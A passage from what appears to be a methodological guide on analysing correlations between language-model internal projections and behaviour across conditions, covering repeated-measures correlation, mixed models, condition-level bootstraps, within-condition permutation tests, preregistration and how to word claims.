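The *repeated-measures correlation* equals the within-condition correlation, but its p-value and confidence interval are based on adjusted degrees of freedom. It has $N-G-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the $N-2$ of Pearson's correlation, because estimating each of the $G$ condition averages uses one degree of freedom.

The adjustment is small when each condition has many cases, but with 324 matched pairs it lowers the degrees of freedom from 646 to 323. If a researcher subtracted each pair's averages and gave the 648 adjusted cases to ordinary software, it would calculate the p-value using twice the correct degrees of freedom.

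The method fits one common slope to all the conditions and measures how well that slope describes them. It assumes that the relation is linear and that cases are independent given their condition. It works with only three or four conditions if they contain enough cases, but the result then applies only to those conditions. If behaviour rises with the projection in some conditions and falls in others, the coefficient can be close to zero, as it would be if there were no relation in any condition. Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting the data to tell the difference.

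Another option is to calculate a separate correlation in each condition and combine them. Ogunade converted each language's correlation to Fisher's $z$, a scale on which its standard error depends almost entirely on sample size, and gave larger samples more weight. The separate correlations also showed that the sign was the same in 12 of the 15 languages. Each language had 600 examples, but with only four cases per condition, the separate correlations would be almost meaningless.

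### Separate slopes between and within conditions

A regression can estimate both relations at once if it splits the projection into two predictors:

$$y_{gi}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,(x_{gi}-\bar x_g)+\beta_B\,\bar x_g+\text{error}$$

The first predictor is the case's distance from its condition's average projection, and its coefficient $\beta_W$ is the slope within conditions. The second predictor is that average, and its coefficient $\beta_B$ is the slope between conditions. The approach goes back to the economist Yair Mundlak, who in 1978 used an equivalent version with the original projection in place of the distance. In his version the coefficient on the average equals $\beta_B-\beta_W$, so its p-value tests whether the two slopes differ.

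Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*, defended this approach against critics who wanted researchers to use the original variable alone. Doing that forces both slopes to be equal, and the estimate is a weighted average of the two. For an ordinary regression,

$$b_{\text{pooled}}=\eta_x^2\,b_{\text{between}}+(1-\eta_x^2)\,b_{\text{within}}$$

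In the twelve cases this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. In a school example from Bell and colleagues, the relations have opposite signs. More able pupils tend to rate themselves higher academically, but among equally able pupils, those in schools with a higher average ability tend to rate themselves lower.

The regression assumes both relations are linear. Random error in the projection flattens $\beta_W$ more than $\beta_B$, but with few conditions the estimate of $\beta_B$ is imprecise. Three conditions give only three averages, and fitting a line to them leaves one degree of freedom. A correlation across three averages must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation across four must exceed 0.95.

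### Mixed models

A *mixed model* extends this regression by treating the conditions as a sample from a larger population of possible conditions:

$$y_{gi}=\beta_0+(\beta_W+w_g)(x_{gi}-\bar x_g)+\beta_B\,\bar x_g+u_g+e_{gi}$$

The *random intercept* $u_g$ lets a condition show more or less of the behaviour than its average projection predicts. The *random slope* $w_g$ lets the relation be steeper in some conditions than in others. The model estimates how much each varies, usually assuming normal distributions. In the R package lme4, the formula is `score ~ dev + avg + (1 + dev | condition)`, where `dev` is the distance and `avg` is the condition average.

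If the same items appear in several conditions, each item needs a random intercept too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks on which several models answer the same questions. A term for the group of questions is not enough, because most of the gain in precision comes from comparing answers to the same question.

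Random slopes matter when a study makes a claim about conditions in general. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated studies of plant height and temperature on two to eight mountains. Temperature had no effect on average, but its effect varied between mountains. A regression that left out the mountains gave a significant effect about 20% of the time, and about 80% when the mountains differed more. A model with random intercepts and slopes kept this rate close to the intended 5% in most cases.

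With few groups, however, the software often estimates a variance of exactly zero and warns of a *singular fit*. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend at least eight groups. If the fit is singular, they advise first removing the correlation between the intercepts and slopes from the model. If it is still singular, they recommend an ordinary regression in which each group has its own intercept and slope.

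Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, is less concerned about having few groups. In his simulations with 3, 5 or 10 sites, the statistical model estimated the variance between sites poorly but the slopes without noticeable bias, even with three sites. But he drew the predictors from the same distribution at every site, whereas in interpretability studies the projection usually differs a great deal between conditions. Having few conditions can then cause serious problems.

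In the twelve cases, for example, if we fit a model with random intercepts and the original projection as its only predictor, the estimated variance between conditions is zero and the slope is 0.95, the same as in the pooled regression. The researchers could truthfully write that they had used a mixed model to account for condition, even though it hadn't changed the slope. Splitting the projection into two predictors gives the correct slopes of 0 and 1.

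Martorell and Bianchi did not split the projection into two predictors in their mixed model. Their coefficient therefore combines the relations within and between conversations, although their separate comparison of conversations at the same turn also found a weak relation.

### Resampling whole conditions

A *bootstrap* measures uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the original data and recalculating the result for each. What to draw depends on the claim. Bakdash and Marusich resample cases within each group, which shows how much the result might change with other cases from the same groups. For a claim about new conditions, researchers should resample whole conditions. Martorell and Bianchi resampled topics, because all eight of their models had conversations about the same 100 topics.

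Resampling conditions assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful if several share a template or come from closely related languages. It also breaks down when there are very few conditions. For the twelve cases, there are only 27 ways to draw three conditions. The correlation is at least 0.947 in the 18 draws that include both C and another condition, and at most 0.18 in the other nine, of which eight leave out C and one contains only C. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.96, but no sample has a correlation near the middle of it. Its width mostly reflects whether a sample happened to include both C and another condition.

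MacKinnon and colleagues usually recommend a different method for regressions, the *wild cluster bootstrap*. It keeps the projections fixed and creates new behaviour scores by flipping the signs of the residuals in randomly chosen conditions. This often works better with a moderate number of conditions, but three conditions allow only eight combinations of sign flips.

### Shuffling within conditions

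A *permutation test* compares the real result with results from shuffled data. If researchers shuffle the behaviour scores across all cases, they also destroy the differences between conditions, so a small p-value may reflect only those differences. To test for a graded relation, they should shuffle scores only within each condition.

In the twelve cases, shuffling within conditions always leaves the pooled correlation between 0.91 and 1. The observed value of 0.95 is near the middle of that range, so it provides no evidence of a relation within conditions.

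This test works with any number of conditions because its result applies only to the conditions tested. It needs enough cases in each condition, and the cases must be interchangeable if the two variables are unrelated. Turns of a conversation are not interchangeable, because neighbouring turns resemble each other and both variables may drift as the conversation goes on.

Researchers can also test a between-condition correlation by shuffling the condition averages. Three averages have only six possible orders, so even a perfect correlation has a one-sided p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. With four conditions the lowest possible value is 0.04.

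### A results paragraph for the twelve cases

A study with the twelve invented cases could report:

> Across 12 prompts in three conditions, the projection and the behaviour score correlated at 0.95. Condition accounted for 95% of the variance in each variable. The three condition averages correlated at 1.00, with a slope of 1.00. Within conditions, the correlation was 0.00 (8 degrees of freedom, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.63) and the slope was 0.00 (−0.82 to 0.82). The pooled correlation was 0.95 without condition A, 0.96 without B and 0.20 without C. The projection separated C from the other two conditions, and C had much higher behaviour scores. We found no evidence that behaviour rises with the projection within a condition, but 12 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

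The confidence intervals keep readers from treating a correlation of 0 as proof that there is no relation. The slopes are worth reporting too, because the interval for the correlation includes fairly strong correlations, but the interval for the slope excludes 1, the slope between conditions, so even this small study has some evidence that the two relations differ.

### Wordings and the evidence they need

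"The projection correlates with behaviour" is true of the twelve cases, but many readers will take it to mean a graded relation. More specific wordings make it clear what the evidence supports:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The projection distinguishes these conditions | Separation on prompts that the researchers did not use to build the direction |
| Conditions with higher projections have more of the behaviour | A between-condition correlation that holds up when each condition is left out |
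| Within a condition, cases with higher projections have more of the behaviour | A within-condition slope whose confidence interval excludes zero |
| Behaviour rises steadily with the projection | Similar slopes within most conditions, and intermediate conditions that fall near the same line |
| The projection predicts behaviour in new conditions | Small prediction errors for conditions that the researchers left out when fitting the line |
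| The representation affects the behaviour | A change in behaviour after changing the representation by a natural amount |

The twelve cases support the first wording for condition C, if the prompts are new, but not the second, because the correlation nearly vanishes without C. Instead of "the projection strongly predicted behaviour (r = 0.95)", an abstract could say "the projection was much higher in the one condition with high behaviour scores", which is about as short.

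### Cost and statistical power

These calculations take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that bootstraps can reuse stored activations and that a permutation test doesn't need many shuffles. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to go below 0.05. Ogunade ran the models once on a laptop without a separate graphics processor, and could then repeat every analysis from the stored outputs in minutes.

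Adding conditions takes work, especially if people have to write the prompts or check a judge's scores. A study that can't add them can still report the numbers for the conditions it has and make a weaker claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. A pooled correlation is a reasonable way to decide which direction to study next, as long as the researchers present it that way.

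Low power is a more serious objection to the correct analysis. Many studies have only three or four conditions, so the analysis will rarely give them a significant between-condition result. Treating the cases as independent would produce significance more often, but only by overstating how much evidence the study provides about conditions in general. If researchers have a fixed budget and want to make a general claim, adding conditions usually helps more than adding prompts to existing ones.

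Published advice on the minimum number of groups ranges from five to about 50. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups for estimating the variance between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests 20 or more for stable variance estimates, but stresses that no single cut-off works for every design. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 for cluster-robust standard errors. It also reports that tests comparing 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%.

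These numbers differ partly because they apply to different methods and quantities. Under any of them, a study with three or four conditions should show each condition's average and slope separately and avoid generalising. The workflow for psychology calls results from fewer than five models "essentially descriptive".

### Choosing conditions after seeing the data

The within-condition correlation depends on how researchers define the conditions, so they could choose definitions that give the result they want. In the Claude data, for example, splitting the Social category into pleasant and unpleasant activities would lower the within-category correlation of 0.35, because much of it comes from the difference between the two. Someone who wanted a correlation to disappear could also group cases by their projection, which would leave almost no variation in projection within each group.

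Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, is a partial answer. The plan should name the conditions, the main correlation and the rule for excluding cases. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends registering in two stages, first the plan for developing the prompts and then, once they work, the final experiment. It also advises choosing a few main hypotheses and labelling everything else as exploratory. Researchers who depart from the plan should report both the planned analysis and the new one.

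Preregistration works less well for language models than for clinical trials. A trial takes years, but a researcher can run a model on a thousand prompts in an afternoon, look at the results, and then register a plan that is sure to succeed. Repeating the study on new prompts is a better safeguard, and it is practical because data is so quick to collect. Researchers can write the new prompts themselves, or have someone else write them, after fixing the conditions and the analysis.

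Researchers can also report the within-condition correlation for every grouping in the design, such as language, topic and prompt template, and publish the values and labels for each case so that others can try different groupings. Ogunade marked two analyses as added after seeing earlier results, and published a record that includes the analyses replaced by later ones.

### Existing guidance from 2025 and 2026

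Recent guidance already covers much of this practice, but in separate places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state how uncertain a finding is, which alternative explanations they tested, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. One test it suggests is shuffling labels. For a correlation across conditions, researchers also need to restrict the shuffling to labels within the same condition.

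A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends finding a circuit again on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs, and tentatively calls it stable if the resulting circuits overlap by more than 0.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling prompts in the same way for a correlation would test how much it depends on individual prompts, but could miss its dependence on one condition. If we resample the twelve cases individually, more than 99% of the samples include at least one case from C, so the pooled correlation would almost always look strong.

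Guidance on evaluating models covers groups more fully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations. The format includes how overall results relate to results for subgroups, which sources of uncertainty the study considered, and whether scores are close to a ceiling. The workflow for psychology includes reporting the number of groups and the intraclass correlation. Both focus on how a model behaves, so a study of projections would need to report the same information for the internal measurement too.

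Ogunade recommends reporting η² alongside any pooled multilingual correlation. This is the closest recommendation to the practice described here, and it adds only one number. But a high η² for the internal measurement doesn't by itself mean that the pooled correlation is misleading, so readers also need the within-language correlation.
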